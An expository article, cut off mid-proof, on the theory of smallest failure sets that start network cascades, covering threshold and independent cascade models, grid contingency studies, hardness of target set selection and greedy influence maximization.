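# Searching for the smallest sets of failures that start cascades in networks of agents

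## What a minimal trigger set is and how cascades are modelled

An agent network is a set of agents (programs, people, banks or machines) connected by links through which one can affect another. A cascade is a chain of failures or adoptions in such a network, where earlier ones cause later ones. For example, a power line trips and other lines overload, or a few people take up a practice and their friends copy them. Some very small disturbances start very large cascades, but most small disturbances don't spread, and it is usually hard to tell in advance which will.

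Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, simulated the grid of the United States and southern Canada, removing three of its more than 100,000 transmission lines at the start of each run. Removing one set of three lines led to 254 failures, while removing others led to no further failures. The average size of a cascade also varied by a factor of ten to a hundred across years, seasons and levels of demand, so the same disturbance could be harmless at one time and serious at another.

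The sociologist Duncan Watts had found the same pattern in a far simpler system in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002). He switched on a single random node in each of 1,000 trials, with the network tuned close to the point where large cascades become impossible. One trial produced a cascade across the whole system, while the cascades in the others stayed tiny. Nothing visible beforehand distinguished that shock from the others.

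### Trigger sets, minimal and minimum

A seed is a node that is failed or active at the start. A trigger set is a set of seeds that starts a system-wide cascade. "System-wide" needs a definite threshold, and changing that threshold can change the trigger sets. Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, call a blackout large when it cuts off at least 5% of the grid's total load. Yang and colleagues set the threshold at 300 megawatts, the size at which North American rules require a report.

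A network of five nodes, a to e, is enough to show how this works. Node c fails if a and b have both failed. Node d fails if c has failed, and e fails if c and d have both failed. Only an outside cause can make a or b fail. The cascade counts as system-wide if c, d and e have all failed by the end.

If a, b, d or e fails alone, no other agent fails. If c fails, d fails next and then e, so {c} is a trigger set. If a and b fail together, they cause c to fail, and then d and e, so {a, b} is also a trigger set. The pair {a, d} is the same size as {a, b} but causes no further failures.

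Of the 32 possible sets of seeds in this network, 20 are trigger sets, but most of them include members they don't need. For example, {a, c} is a trigger set only because it contains c. A minimal trigger set is one that stops being a trigger set if any member is removed, and this network has two, {c} and {a, b}. A minimum trigger set has the fewest members of any trigger set in the network, and the only one here is {c}. So {a, b} is minimal but not minimum, and neither {a} nor {b} is a trigger set.

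A minimal trigger set, one that no longer works if any member is removed, can be much larger than the smallest trigger set. In *Minimal percolating sets in bootstrap percolation*, Morris studied an n by n square grid where a site becomes infected once two of its neighbours are. The smallest set that infects the whole grid has n sites, but Morris proved that there are also minimal sets with about 4n²/33 sites, roughly an eighth of the grid. A search that starts with a large trigger set and removes members until none can be spared will therefore end at a minimal set, but that set may be much larger than the smallest.

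### Four searches that are easy to confuse

Researchers who look for dangerous sets of failures are often after different things. There are at least four tasks, and the five-node network gives each its own answer:

- Find the smallest trigger set. The answer is {c}.
- Find the most damaging set of a given size k. For k = 1 it is {c}, with three failures in the end. For k = 2 it is {a, b}, which takes down all five nodes, while {a, c} takes down four.
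- List all the minimal trigger sets. They are {c} and {a, b}.
- Find the trigger sets most likely to occur. That depends on how often each node fails. If a and b each fail independently with probability 1/10 and c with probability 1/1,000, then {a, b} has probability 1/100 and is ten times as likely as {c}.

The most damaging pair, {a, b}, does not include the most damaging single node, c. Someone who picked c first and then looked for its best partner would never find {a, b}.

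Work on social influence mostly searches for the best set of size k. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, gave this task its standard form, which is to choose the k seeds that maximize the expected number of nodes active at the end. Their motivation was marketing, where a firm has a budget for k free samples.

Grid engineers more often want the list of minimal trigger sets, or the likely part of it. Rezaei and colleagues worked with a model of the Polish grid that has 2,896 branches (lines and transformers). They first adjusted it to be N-1 secure, meaning that it survives the loss of any one component. They then checked all of the roughly 4.2 million possible pairs of branches and found 540 whose joint loss causes a large blackout, or about one in 7,800. Engineers call each pair an N-2 contingency, the k = 2 case of an N-k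 contingency, in which k components fail at nearly the same time.

To compare such sets, Rezaei and colleagues define the risk of a contingency as its probability times the size of the blackout that follows. They assume outages are independent, so a set's probability is the product of its members' probabilities, and larger sets quickly become very unlikely. Independence is a strong assumption, since one storm can take out two lines at once. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (2019) addresses correlated outages.

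These tasks differ from measuring how a network copes with random failures. *TANGCO* (Irsoy, Akoglu and Yagan, 2026) scores a network by the average share of nodes that survive across all initial failure sets of a given size, and leaves the worst case out of scope. In the five-node network, an initial pair of failures leaves 2.9 nodes failed on average, while the worst pair leaves all five failed. In a large network, where dangerous sets are rare, they can have almost no effect on the average.

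### The rules by which failures spread

Whether a set is a trigger set depends on the rule of spreading. Four rules account for much of the literature.

Under the fixed-threshold model, which the five-node network follows, a node becomes active when a known number or fraction of its neighbours is active. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. His example is a crowd of 100 in a square, with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by another with threshold 2, the crowd is almost identical, but the riot stops at a single rioter. Adding any one rioter from outside would then set off the rest.

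In Granovetter's crowd, everyone reacts to everyone, so there is no network. If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is at most x, and r(t) is the share rioting at time t, then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the riot settles where F(r) = r. Watts applied the threshold rule to a network, where each node reacts only to its own neighbours. A node with k neighbours switches on when at least a fraction φ of them are on, and then stays on. If φ is at most 1/k, one active neighbour is enough to switch the node on, and Watts calls such nodes vulnerable. With φ = 0.18, a node is vulnerable if it has five neighbours or fewer.

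This partly explains why only one of the 1,000 trials produced a cascade. In Watts's random networks, one seed can start a system-wide cascade only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster covering a sizeable share of the network and the seed is in or next to that cluster. When nodes have many neighbours, few of them are vulnerable, so failures from most seeds stop almost immediately. The rare seed that reaches the cluster activates all of it, and the stable nodes then fail too because several of their neighbours are active.

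The linear threshold model replaces the known threshold with a random one. In Kempe and colleagues' version, each neighbour w of a node v has a weight b(v,w), and these weights sum to at most 1. Each node v has a threshold θ(v), drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 before the process starts, and becomes active once the total weight of its active neighbours reaches θ(v). The thresholds are random because the modeller doesn't know how easily each person is swayed, and the calculation averages over the possible values.

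In the independent cascade model, a node v that becomes active gets one chance to activate each inactive neighbour w. It succeeds with a fixed probability p(v,w), regardless of what has happened before. Kempe and colleagues credit this rule to earlier marketing research by Goldenberg, Libai and Muller.

These rules can all be written as the probability that a node has become active once a number a of its neighbours are active, the form that *Efficient message passing for cascade size distributions* uses for a whole family of models. With a fixed threshold, this probability jumps from 0 to 1 when a reaches the threshold. In the linear threshold model, if the node has d neighbours with equal weights adding up to 1, it rises linearly as a/d. In the independent cascade model with the same probability p on every link, it is 1 − (1 − p)^a, which rises steeply at first and then flattens.

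The five-node network shows the difference. The table gives the probability that c, d and e all fail. In the linear threshold model, the weights at each node are equal and add up to 1. In the independent cascade model, every link has p = 1/2.

| Rule | Seed {a} | Seeds {a, b} | Seed {c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear threshold | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent cascade | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

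On its own, node a is harmless under the fixed rule but quite dangerous under the other two. Under a random rule, a set triggers a cascade only with some probability, so the definition of a trigger set needs a cut-off probability. Under the independent cascade model, node a alone qualifies if the cut-off is 15% but not if it is 25%.

Under the fourth rule, load redistribution, each node has a load and a capacity. When a node fails, its load moves to other nodes, and any node pushed over its capacity also fails. In the five-node network, c could, for example, have enough spare capacity to absorb the load of a or of b, but not both. *Capacity-Aware Redistribution Control for Mitigation of Cascading Failures in Networks* (2026) simulates two failed nodes with a common surviving neighbour and plans both transfers together because they draw on the same spare capacity.

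Versions of the rule differ in where a failed node's load goes. In the model of Irsoy and colleagues, a failed node with load ℓ and m working neighbours adds ℓ/m to each of them, so overload spreads only between neighbours. *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, by Motter and Lai, defines a node's load as the number of shortest paths that run through it and sets its capacity at (1 + α) times its initial load. Removing a node reroutes paths across the network, so the next node to overload may be far away. With α = 0.2, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes from a network of about 5,000 shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others, while removing a random node usually did little.

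Real grids are closer to the second version, because power redistributes over all available routes. *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017) describes how the loss of one line can overload lines away from the earlier failures. This seems to have limits, since Yang and colleagues found that although cascades often travelled far from the lines that started them, the lines at risk tended to lie in the same broad region.

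### Simple and complex contagion

Whether these rules describe a simple or a complex contagion matters a good deal for the search. In a simple contagion, one exposure can be enough, and each contact has the same independent chance of passing the state on, as in standard models of infectious disease. In a complex contagion, a node needs several exposures. *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* defines this requirement as a critical number or a critical fraction of neighbours. Granovetter's everyday example is that some people repeat a rumour only after they have heard it from more than one source.

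The independent cascade model is a simple contagion. A fixed-threshold model is a complex contagion wherever nodes need two or more active neighbours to activate. In the linear threshold model, the type of contagion depends on each node's randomly drawn threshold, since a node with a low threshold may need only one active neighbour and a node with a high threshold may need nearly all its neighbours to be active.

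Testing nodes one at a time is informative under simple contagion, because every seed that matters has some effect alone, but under complex contagion it can miss a trigger set entirely. Nodes a and b would each appear harmless if tested separately. They are dangerous only together, and only because both act on c, so the seeds' relative positions matter. Similarly, in grid simulations by Yang and colleagues, the line failures behind large cascades tended to be closer to each other, and closer to the lines at risk, than those behind small ones.

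### What an initial failure is in practice

In grid studies, a seed is usually a line or transformer that goes out of service for an outside reason, such as extreme weather or operator error, but it can also be a generator. In studies of bank networks, the seed is a bank that the researcher assumes has failed. Its counterparties take losses, and any bank whose losses exceed its capital also fails, so capital plays much the same role as spare capacity in a grid.

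What counts as a seed is less settled for groups of language-model agents. It may be an agent under an attacker's control, an agent that starts out with a false claim, or simply the first agent to post something. In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (Huang, 2026), the cascade began from the account that first posted the message. Each agent had the profile of a Bluesky user and estimated how likely that user was to reshare a post. Huang criticises the independent cascade and linear threshold models for reducing the content of a message, the reader's profile and the surrounding community to a single transmission probability. Experiments can test whether these models still describe how language-model agents behave.

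### Monotone and submodular cascades

Two properties of a spreading rule largely determine which search methods are reliable. The first is monotonicity, which means that adding seeds never makes the cascade smaller. The five-node network has this property, and so do the threshold and independent cascade models above. In a monotone model, the minimal trigger sets determine all the others, because every set that contains one of them is also a trigger set.

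Rezaei and colleagues report that adding an outage to a set that causes a blackout in a power grid sometimes makes the blackout smaller. This can happen when the extra outage steers power away from a line that would have overloaded. When they assumed that a set of three outages containing a dangerous pair does exactly as much damage as the pair alone, they overstated the risk from triples by only 2.5%.

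Non-monotone behaviour also complicates the meaning of "minimal". In a monotone model, if a trigger set no longer starts a cascade whenever one member is removed, then no smaller set inside it is a trigger set. This does not always hold in a non-monotone model. Removing any one outage from a set of four might prevent the cascade, even though two of those outages alone would start one.

A rule is submodular if it has diminishing returns, so that a seed adds no more to a larger seed set than to a smaller one contained in it. Write f(S) for the size of the cascade that the set S starts. Then for any S contained in T, and any node v outside T,

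f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {v}) − f(T).

The five-node network fails this test. With fixed thresholds, b adds only its own failure when nothing else has failed, but adds four failures once a has failed. Under the linear threshold model, with the weights used in the table, b adds 2.5 failures on average in both cases, and the condition holds. Kempe and colleagues proved that expected cascade size is submodular under the linear threshold and independent cascade models in general, so a greedy method that adds the best seed one at a time has a performance guarantee under those models. The guarantee does not carry over to fixed thresholds, because two nodes that are harmless separately can cause a large cascade together, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

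## What has been proved about the difficulty of finding the smallest set

A search for the smallest trigger set doesn't have to try every subset of agents, and sometimes it doesn't have to try any. Trying them all can take a very long time. A network of 1,000 agents has about 8.25 trillion subsets of size five. A computer that simulated a million of them every second would need about 95 days to try them all, and about 43 years for the subsets of size six.

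The smallest set can be easy to find even when there are far too many subsets to check one by one, so showing that the problem is hard in general takes a proof. Suppose 1,000 agents are all linked to one another and each fails once five others have failed. Four seeds cause no further failures and any five bring down the whole network, so the smallest trigger set has five members. If the agents instead form a ring and each fails as soon as one neighbour has, a single seed is enough. If each fails only after both neighbours have, the smallest trigger set has 500 members, made up of every second agent.

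Computer scientists study this problem under the name target set selection. Given a network and a known threshold t(v) for each node v, the task is to find the fewest seeds that eventually activate every node. A set of seeds that does this is called a contagious set. A smallest contagious set is a minimum trigger set when a "system-wide" cascade means one that reaches every node.

### Vertex cover as a special case

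If each node's threshold equals its number of neighbours, a node that is not a seed fails only after all its neighbours have. When two linked nodes are both outside the seed set, neither ever fails, because each can fail only after the other. A contagious set must therefore contain at least one end of every link. Conversely, any set that contains at least one end of every link is contagious, because every node outside it has only seeds for neighbours and fails in the first round.

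A set of agents that touches every link is a vertex cover, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard. If a method could solve every case in time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size, it would lead to similarly fast methods for thousands of other problems, for which decades of work have produced none. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP. Target set selection includes vertex cover as a special case, so it is NP-hard too.

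An NP-hard problem can still be easy to approximate, or to solve exactly when the answer is small, and vertex cover is an example of both. A simple approximation algorithm picks a link with neither end chosen, chooses both ends, and repeats until every link has a chosen end. The links it picks share no nodes, and any cover needs an end of each, so the result is at most twice the minimum size. To look for a cover of five nodes, an algorithm can pick any link and try each of its ends, since one of them must be in the cover, then do the same with the next uncovered link. Five rounds of this give at most 32 cases instead of 8.25 trillion. *Parameterized Approximability of Influence in Social Networks* notes both results for thresholds equal to the degree. More worrying results show that neither holds once thresholds can vary.

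### Limits on approximation

Chen proved in 2009 that no efficient algorithm can always find a contagious set within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) of the minimum size, for any fixed ε > 0, where n is the number of nodes. The proof relies on the assumption that NP problems have no quasi-polynomial algorithms, which are only slightly slower than polynomial ones. The factor eventually exceeds every power of log n but stays below every power of n. With ε = 1/2 it is about 22 at a million nodes and about 44 at a billion, although the theorem describes only growth and gives no figure for any particular network.

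Simple thresholds don't make the problem much easier. The hardness result still holds when every threshold is at most two and every node has a bounded number of links, and also when each node activates once half its neighbours have. It also holds for activating a fixed fraction of the network, which is closer to what "system-wide" usually means in practice.

The construction includes a small component that turns an ordinary two-way link into a one-way link. A ring of four nodes between u and v lets u affect v but not the reverse. The node next to v has threshold two and the other three have threshold one. If u fails, the failure spreads along both sides of the ring, so the node next to v has two failed neighbours and fails, and the failure reaches v. If v fails first, that node has only one failed neighbour and does not fail. With one-way links, a network can imitate almost any logical device.

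Feige and Kogan (2019), in *Target Set Selection for Conservative Populations*, found how little it takes. Chen's factor applies even to networks where every node has exactly three links and a threshold of one or two, and P ≠ NP is enough as an assumption. If all the thresholds are one, or all are two, the problem on networks with at most three links per node is solvable in polynomial time. It is the mixture that makes it hard. With every threshold equal to two, the number of links decides:

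| Links per node | Finding the smallest set when every threshold is two |
|---|---|
| 3 | Polynomial time |
| 4 | NP-hard to approximate arbitrarily closely; a factor of roughly √n is achievable |
| 5 | Chen's factor is out of reach |

The true difficulty may be much worse than Chen's factor. The best general guarantee that Feige and Kogan report is a factor of order n/log n, which is barely better than seeding everybody, and they leave open whether any algorithm achieves n^δ with δ below 1. In *On Approximating Target Set Selection*, Charikar, Naamad and Wirth (2016) ruled out any factor better than about √n, but under the stronger assumption that no efficient algorithm can tell a random network from one with a small, more densely connected group of nodes planted in it.

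A dense group is a good place to start a cascade. In a simplified version of the argument, a network of 100 million nodes without a hidden dense group needs about 10,000 seeds to fail within four rounds. If the network has a hidden dense group of 10,000 nodes, about 100 seeds placed inside it bring down the group, which then brings down the rest. An algorithm that reliably came close to the minimum number of seeds would therefore reveal whether the network contained such a group, which can be very hard to detect.

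### When the smallest set is small

Defenders care most about trigger sets of three or five members. Small vertex covers are easier to find than large ones, but *Parameterized Inapproximability of Target Set Selection and Generalizations* (Bazgan, Chopin and colleagues, 2014) showed that this doesn't extend to contagious sets with general thresholds. Let k be the size of the smallest contagious set. Unless the complexity classes FPT and W[P] coincide, which most specialists think unlikely, no algorithm whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n can guarantee a contagious set within a factor of the smallest that depends on k alone. This is true even if the running time can grow arbitrarily fast with k. The result holds for majority thresholds and for thresholds of at most two.

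Their proof turns a logic circuit into a network. An "and" gate becomes a node whose threshold equals its number of inputs, and an "or" gate becomes a node with threshold one. Node c in the five-node network is an "and" gate. The circuit's output feeds back to all its inputs, so once the output switches on, every node does. Several copies of the circuit share the same inputs, which makes it pointless to place a seed inside any one copy. The smallest contagious set is then the smallest set of inputs that switches the circuit on. Finding that set was already known to be hard to approximate in this way.

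For a fixed k, trying every subset takes time of order n^k multiplied by the time for one simulation. Charikar and colleagues showed that on directed networks, for k of three or more, no algorithm can reduce the exponent k by any fixed amount unless the strong exponential time hypothesis is false. This hypothesis holds, roughly, that no method for solving the standard satisfiability problem of logic is substantially faster than trying every assignment. If it is true, the count of 8.25 trillion subsets is about right as an estimate of the work needed on the worst directed networks, although the count alone doesn't prove this.

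The results above assume that an attacker takes over agents outright and at equal cost. Cordasco, Gargano and colleagues (2016), in *Whom to befriend to influence people*, instead let outsiders add links, each of which lowers one agent's threshold by one. In a star of 1,000 nodes whose centre has threshold 1,000, seeding the centre alone is enough, but a single outsider has to link to all 1,000 nodes. Chen's factor also applies to this version. *Intervention problems in the Linear Threshold Model* (2026) reports that the problem remains NP-complete when the cost of influencing an agent is proportional to the influence applied. Partial influence makes some cases easier. Feige and Kogan note that when thresholds equal degrees, the lowest-cost mix of partial incentives can be computed in polynomial time, but the smallest seed set cannot unless P = NP.

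### Networks where the minimum is computable

On a tree, a network without loops, an algorithm can find the smallest set in one pass from the leaves up to a chosen root. At each node, it counts the children that are seeds or would fail even if the node did not. If the count reaches the node's threshold, the node fails too. If the count is one short, the algorithm moves on, because the parent may also fail and bring the count up to the threshold. If the count is two or more short, the algorithm seeds the node, since even the parent's failure wouldn't be enough. The root has no parent, so the algorithm seeds it if its count is short at all.

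The minimum can be hard to guess even when it is easy to compute. In *Minimum Contagious Sets in Trees with Degree-Proportional Thresholds*, Choi and McDevitt (2026) worked out every size the minimum can take when each node fails once the same fraction of its neighbours has failed. For trees of 1,000 nodes and a fraction of 0.18, the value in Watts's example, by their formula the minimum can be any size from 1 to 166. These trees differ only in how their nodes are connected.

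Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. It is defined by covering the network with overlapping groups of nodes, called bags, and arranging the bags in a tree so that the two ends of every link share a bag and the bags containing any given node form a connected part of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the number of nodes in its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width possible. A tree with at least one link has treewidth 1 and a ring has treewidth 2. When the bags are small, the parts of the network on either side of a bag affect each other only through the few nodes in that bag, so an algorithm can solve the problem on each part separately and then combine the solutions.

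*Some Results on the Target Set Selection Problem* (Chiang, Huang and colleagues, 2011) reports that Ben-Zwi and colleagues found an exact algorithm for networks of n nodes and treewidth w, with a running time of n to a power proportional to w. If the constant of proportionality is one or more, this is hopeless for 1,000 nodes and w = 10. The running time grows much more slowly with n if no node has many links. Without that limit, such an improvement is probably impossible. Ren and Bodlaender (2026), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Problems on Outer k-Planar Graphs*, list the problem as complete for XALP, a class thought to lie beyond algorithms of this faster kind. They found an exception for networks drawn with the nodes on a circle and each link a straight line crossed by at most k others, where the exponent of n doesn't depend on k. Their algorithm needs the drawing as an input, though,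 and finding one is itself hard.

Chiang and colleagues gave linear-time algorithms for two further classes of network. The first is chordal networks, in which every loop of four or more nodes has a shortcut link across it, with no threshold above two. The second is block-cactus networks, which consist of rings and fully linked groups joined at single nodes, with any thresholds.

For arbitrary wiring, exact algorithms beat a search through all 2^n subsets, but not by enough to matter for large networks. *Solving Target Set Selection with Bounded Thresholds Faster than 2^n* (Bliznets and Sagunov, 2018) gives algorithms that take about 1.90345^n steps for thresholds of at most two and 1.98577^n for thresholds of at most three. At 100 nodes, the first takes about 140 times fewer steps than 2^n, but still close to 10^28. Bliznets and Sagunov left open whether any algorithm can achieve a base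 below 2 for unrestricted thresholds.

### Smallest sets in random networks

Hardness proofs concern the worst network anyone can construct. Feige, Krivelevich and Reichman (2016), in *Contagious Sets in Random Graphs*, asked about typical ones. In their model, each pair of nodes has a link with the same probability p = d/n, so d is roughly the average number of links, and every node has the same threshold r, at least two. Over a wide range of d, the smallest contagious set almost always has a size of order

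n / (d^(r/(r−1)) log d).

They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that typically comes within a constant factor of this. For r = 2, a node with one failed neighbour needs only one more to fail. Some of these nodes are linked in clusters, and seeding one node in a cluster makes the whole cluster fail. The algorithm seeds one node in each of the largest clusters, then repeats from the enlarged set of failures.

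In a network of this sort with a million nodes, an average of 20 links per node and a threshold of two, about 1,250 randomly chosen seeds make nearly every node fail. The best possible set is smaller by a factor that grows only like log d, where d is the average number of links per node. The gain from choosing carefully is limited because the network has few places where seeds are especially effective, unlike a network with a hidden dense group.

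Denser networks can have very small contagious sets. Feige and colleagues found that two seeds are enough for r = 2 once p passes a level of order 1/√(n log n), and *Thresholds for contagious sets in random graphs* (2016) located the transition precisely. Some set of r seeds activates the entire network above the transition, while any r seeds activate at most on the order of log n nodes below it. A network in which every node has links to at least half the others always contains a contagious pair at threshold two, whether or not the network is random (*Contagious Sets in Dense Graphs*, 2015). Finding such a pair among 1,000 agents requires testing at most 499,500 pairs.

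*Minimal contagious sets in random regular graphs* (Guggiola and Semerjian, 2014) estimates the size of the smallest set in random networks where every node has the same number of links. It uses the cavity method, a technique from statistical physics. The method's predictions are not proofs, though mathematicians have since confirmed its answers for some related problems.

### Real networks and proofs that no smaller set exists

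Realistic network structure does not reliably remove the difficulty. This matters because the worst-case theorems use one-way rings and copied circuits, which no power company or software team builds, and the random-network results give further reason to doubt that those theorems apply to real systems. *Beyond Worst-Case (In)approximability of Nonsubmodular Influence Maximization* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2017) studies networks made of communities nested inside larger communities, with stronger ties at the lower levels. It proves that, even in these networks, finding the largest cascade from a fixed number of seeds is NP-hard to approximate within almost a factor of n. When influence between communities runs in only one direction, the optimum can be computed in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore comes from feedback between communities, which is common in real organisations and markets.

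Even if heuristics do well in practice, it is still hard to prove that a trigger set is the smallest. If a search finds a trigger set of twelve agents, one simulation confirms that it works. But for general networks, nobody knows how to write a short proof, which others can check quickly, that no set of eleven works.

For some networks, a counting argument gives a useful lower bound on the size of the smallest contagious set. Feige and Kogan use this argument, which comes from *Combinatorial Model and Bounds for Target Set Selection*. Each agent that fails without being a seed must have at least as many links to agents that failed earlier as its threshold. No link counts twice, so the thresholds of all the non-seeds add up to at most the number of links. If 1,000 agents each have four links and a threshold of three, there are 2,000 links, so at most 666 agents can fail without being seeds,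 and every contagious set has at least 334 members. With a threshold of two, the same argument allows all 1,000 to fail without being seeds, so it gives no useful lower bound.

Choi and McDevitt use another kind of bound, based on resistant groups. A group of agents is resistant if each member has fewer neighbours outside the group than its threshold, so no member can be the first in the group to fail unless it is a seed. Every contagious set must therefore include someone from every resistant group, and ten resistant groups with no members in common require at least ten seeds. In the ring where both neighbours must fail first, each adjacent pair is resistant. The ring divides into 500 separate pairs, so the bound is 500 seeds, which is the true minimum. The bound always equals the true minimum on trees, but it can be much too low on other networks. In the fully linked network of 1,000 agents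 with threshold five, every resistant group has at least 996 members, so any two overlap and the bound is one, while the true minimum is five.

A simple argument settles that last case, but there may be no such argument for an irregular network of the same size. A reported set of twelve failures shows only that the minimum is twelve or less, unless it is backed by an exhaustive search, a proof that uses the network's structure, or a matching lower bound.

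## Influence maximization: choosing seeds greedily, with a guarantee

With fixed thresholds, probably no efficient algorithm can come close to the smallest trigger set on every network. A related problem, picking the k seeds that give the largest cascade on average, is much more tractable under the independent cascade and linear threshold models. Computer scientists call this problem influence maximization. Here σ(S) denotes the expected number of active nodes at the end of a cascade that starts from the set S.

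The standard method is greedy. It starts with no seeds, adds the node that raises σ the most, and repeats until it has k seeds. Kempe and colleagues proved that the expected cascade from these seeds is always at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible, less a small error from estimating σ. Their proof also shows fairly clearly which kinds of cascade the method suits.

### Why random cascades have diminishing returns

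Suppose nodes u and w each have a link to v. When either becomes active, it activates v with probability 0.5, like a coin flip. It makes no difference whether the coin is flipped at that moment or was flipped before the cascade began and kept hidden until then. So Kempe and colleagues flip the coins for all the links in advance. A link is live if its coin flip succeeds and blocked otherwise. A node ends up active exactly when a path of live links leads to it from a seed.

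Once the coins have landed, nothing random remains, and finding the size of the cascade is a matter of counting the nodes that the seeds can reach. The three-node network has four equally likely outcomes:

| Live links | Active nodes from u | Active nodes from w | Active nodes from u and w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Only u to v | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Only w to v | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 2 |
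| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.75 |

Seeds u and w each have an expected spread of 1.5 alone. Adding w to u raises the total to 2.75, a gain of only 1.25, because when both links are live, both seeds reach node v, which is counted only once.

The same thing happens in any network. For a given set of coin flips, a new seed adds the nodes that it can reach and the earlier seeds can't. The number of such nodes never rises as the seed set grows, so the spread is submodular for that set of flips. The expected spread σ is an average over all possible sets of flips, weighted by their probabilities, and an average of submodular functions is submodular.

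For the linear threshold model, drawing the thresholds in advance doesn't work. Suppose seeds u and w each have weight 0.5 at v, and v draws a threshold of 0.7. Neither seed activates v alone, but together they do, so the first seed adds one active node and the second adds two. Kempe and colleagues instead used a random process with the same distribution of outcomes, in which each node picks at most one of its incoming links, with probability equal to the link's weight, and only that link is live.

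To see why the two processes agree, suppose v's active neighbours have total weight B and haven't activated it, and then new neighbours with total weight x become active. In the threshold process, v's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between B and 1, so v activates with probability x/(1 − B). In the link-picking process, given that v picked none of the earlier neighbours, it picked one of the new ones with the same probability, x/(1 − B). The final active sets therefore have the same distribution, and the counting argument still applies.

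This matters for software too, since many algorithms optimize over a fixed batch of simulated cascades. *Efficient Algorithms for Influence Maximization in General Models and Observed Cascades* (2026) points out that spread is a submodular function of the seeds in each sample of live links from the independent cascade model, but generally not in each sample from direct simulation of linear thresholds.

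### From diminishing returns to 63%

Let S* be the best possible set of k seeds, and suppose the greedy method has chosen some seeds. The gap is σ(S*) minus the expected spread from those seeds. Adding all k members of S* would close the whole gap, because extra seeds never make the cascade smaller. By submodularity, each member adds at least as much if it is added now as it would after the others. At least one member must therefore close at least 1/k of the gap alone, and the greedy method picks a node that is at least as good.

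Each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, so after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)^k of it remains, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%. The guarantee is somewhat better for small sets, at 75% for two seeds, 67% for five and 65% for ten. Kempe and colleagues credit this part of the argument to Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, who proved it for monotone submodular functions in general.

In the five-node network, under the independent cascade model with probability 1/2 on every link, the greedy method picks the wrong pair of seeds but still gets 87% of the best expected spread. The best single seed is c, with an expected spread of about 2.13, just ahead of a and b at 2.06. The greedy method therefore takes c and then a or b, for an expected spread of about 3.13. The best pair is {a, b}, with about 3.59.

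No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible spread on every directed network unless P = NP. Kempe and colleagues proved this in their 2015 journal version by reducing from maximum coverage, the problem of choosing k sets with the largest possible union. Networks where influence runs equally in both directions are slightly easier. *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* (Seddighin, 2026) cites work by Khanna and Lucier that beats 63% on them.

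Computing σ exactly for even one set of seeds is also intractable in general, so in practice the greedy method estimates it by simulation. This weakens the guarantee by an amount ε, which can be made arbitrarily small with enough runs, so the guarantee is usually written 1 − 1/e − ε.

Kempe and colleagues tested the method on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by co-authorship, using up to 30 seeds. Under the linear threshold model, the greedy seeds produced cascades about 18% larger than those started by the physicists with the most links, and over 40% larger than those started by the physicists with the shortest average distance to everyone else. This is probably because many prominent physicists are close to one another in the network, so seeding all of them is partly wasteful.

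This waste was extreme under the independent cascade model with a link probability of 10%. One well-chosen seed activated almost a quarter of the network, probably including most of the other hubs. Adding those hubs as seeds added almost nothing to the spread, and beyond 12 seeds even random selection did better than either ranking. Greedy selection beat the usual rankings in this experiment, but the link probabilities were assumptions. The network was also too large for anyone to compute the best seed set, so the experiment could not measure how close greedy selection came to it.

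### Where the guarantee fails

The method can do much worse under fixed thresholds. Given two seeds in the five-node network, it picks c first and so misses {a, b}, ending with four failures instead of five. Now suppose an attacker can't compromise c directly, so that c can fail only through a and b. Each remaining node adds only one failure on its own, so the method has an even chance of starting with a useful node, a or b. If it picks d or e, any second seed also adds only one failure, and the method ends with two failures where five were possible. In a network of 1,000 agents with a single dangerous pair and no dangerous individuals, the first choice has a 1 in 500 chance of being right.

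In general, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a cascade within a factor n^(1−ε) of the largest, for any fixed ε > 0, unless P = NP. Kempe and colleagues proved this with a three-layer network. A node in the middle layer fails as soon as any of its neighbours in the first layer fails. The third layer is far larger than the other two, and its nodes fail only after the whole middle layer has. If k seeds can make the whole middle layer fail, nearly the whole network fails. Otherwise, the third layer survives except for any seeds in it. An efficient algorithm with that guarantee could tell these two cases apart and so solve set cover, which is NP-hard.

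Many real cascades fit neither extreme, but *Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks* (Mossel and Roch, 2009) proves a theorem that covers a wide range of cases in between. Each node v has an activation function f_v, which gives every set S of active neighbours a value between 0 and 1, and gives the empty set 0. Thresholds are random, as in the linear threshold model, and a node activates once f_v(S) reaches its threshold, so f_v(S) is in effect the probability that the neighbours in S are enough to activate v. If every f_v is monotone and submodular, then so is σ. Diminishing returns at each node therefore give diminishing returns for the whole network, and the 63% guarantee follows.

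Kempe and colleagues had conjectured this in 2003 but could prove it only for special cases. The obstacle is visible in the example where v draws 0.7. Submodularity is equivalent to the condition that, for any two seed sets A and B,

σ(A) + σ(B) ≥ σ(A ∩ B) + σ(A ∪ B).

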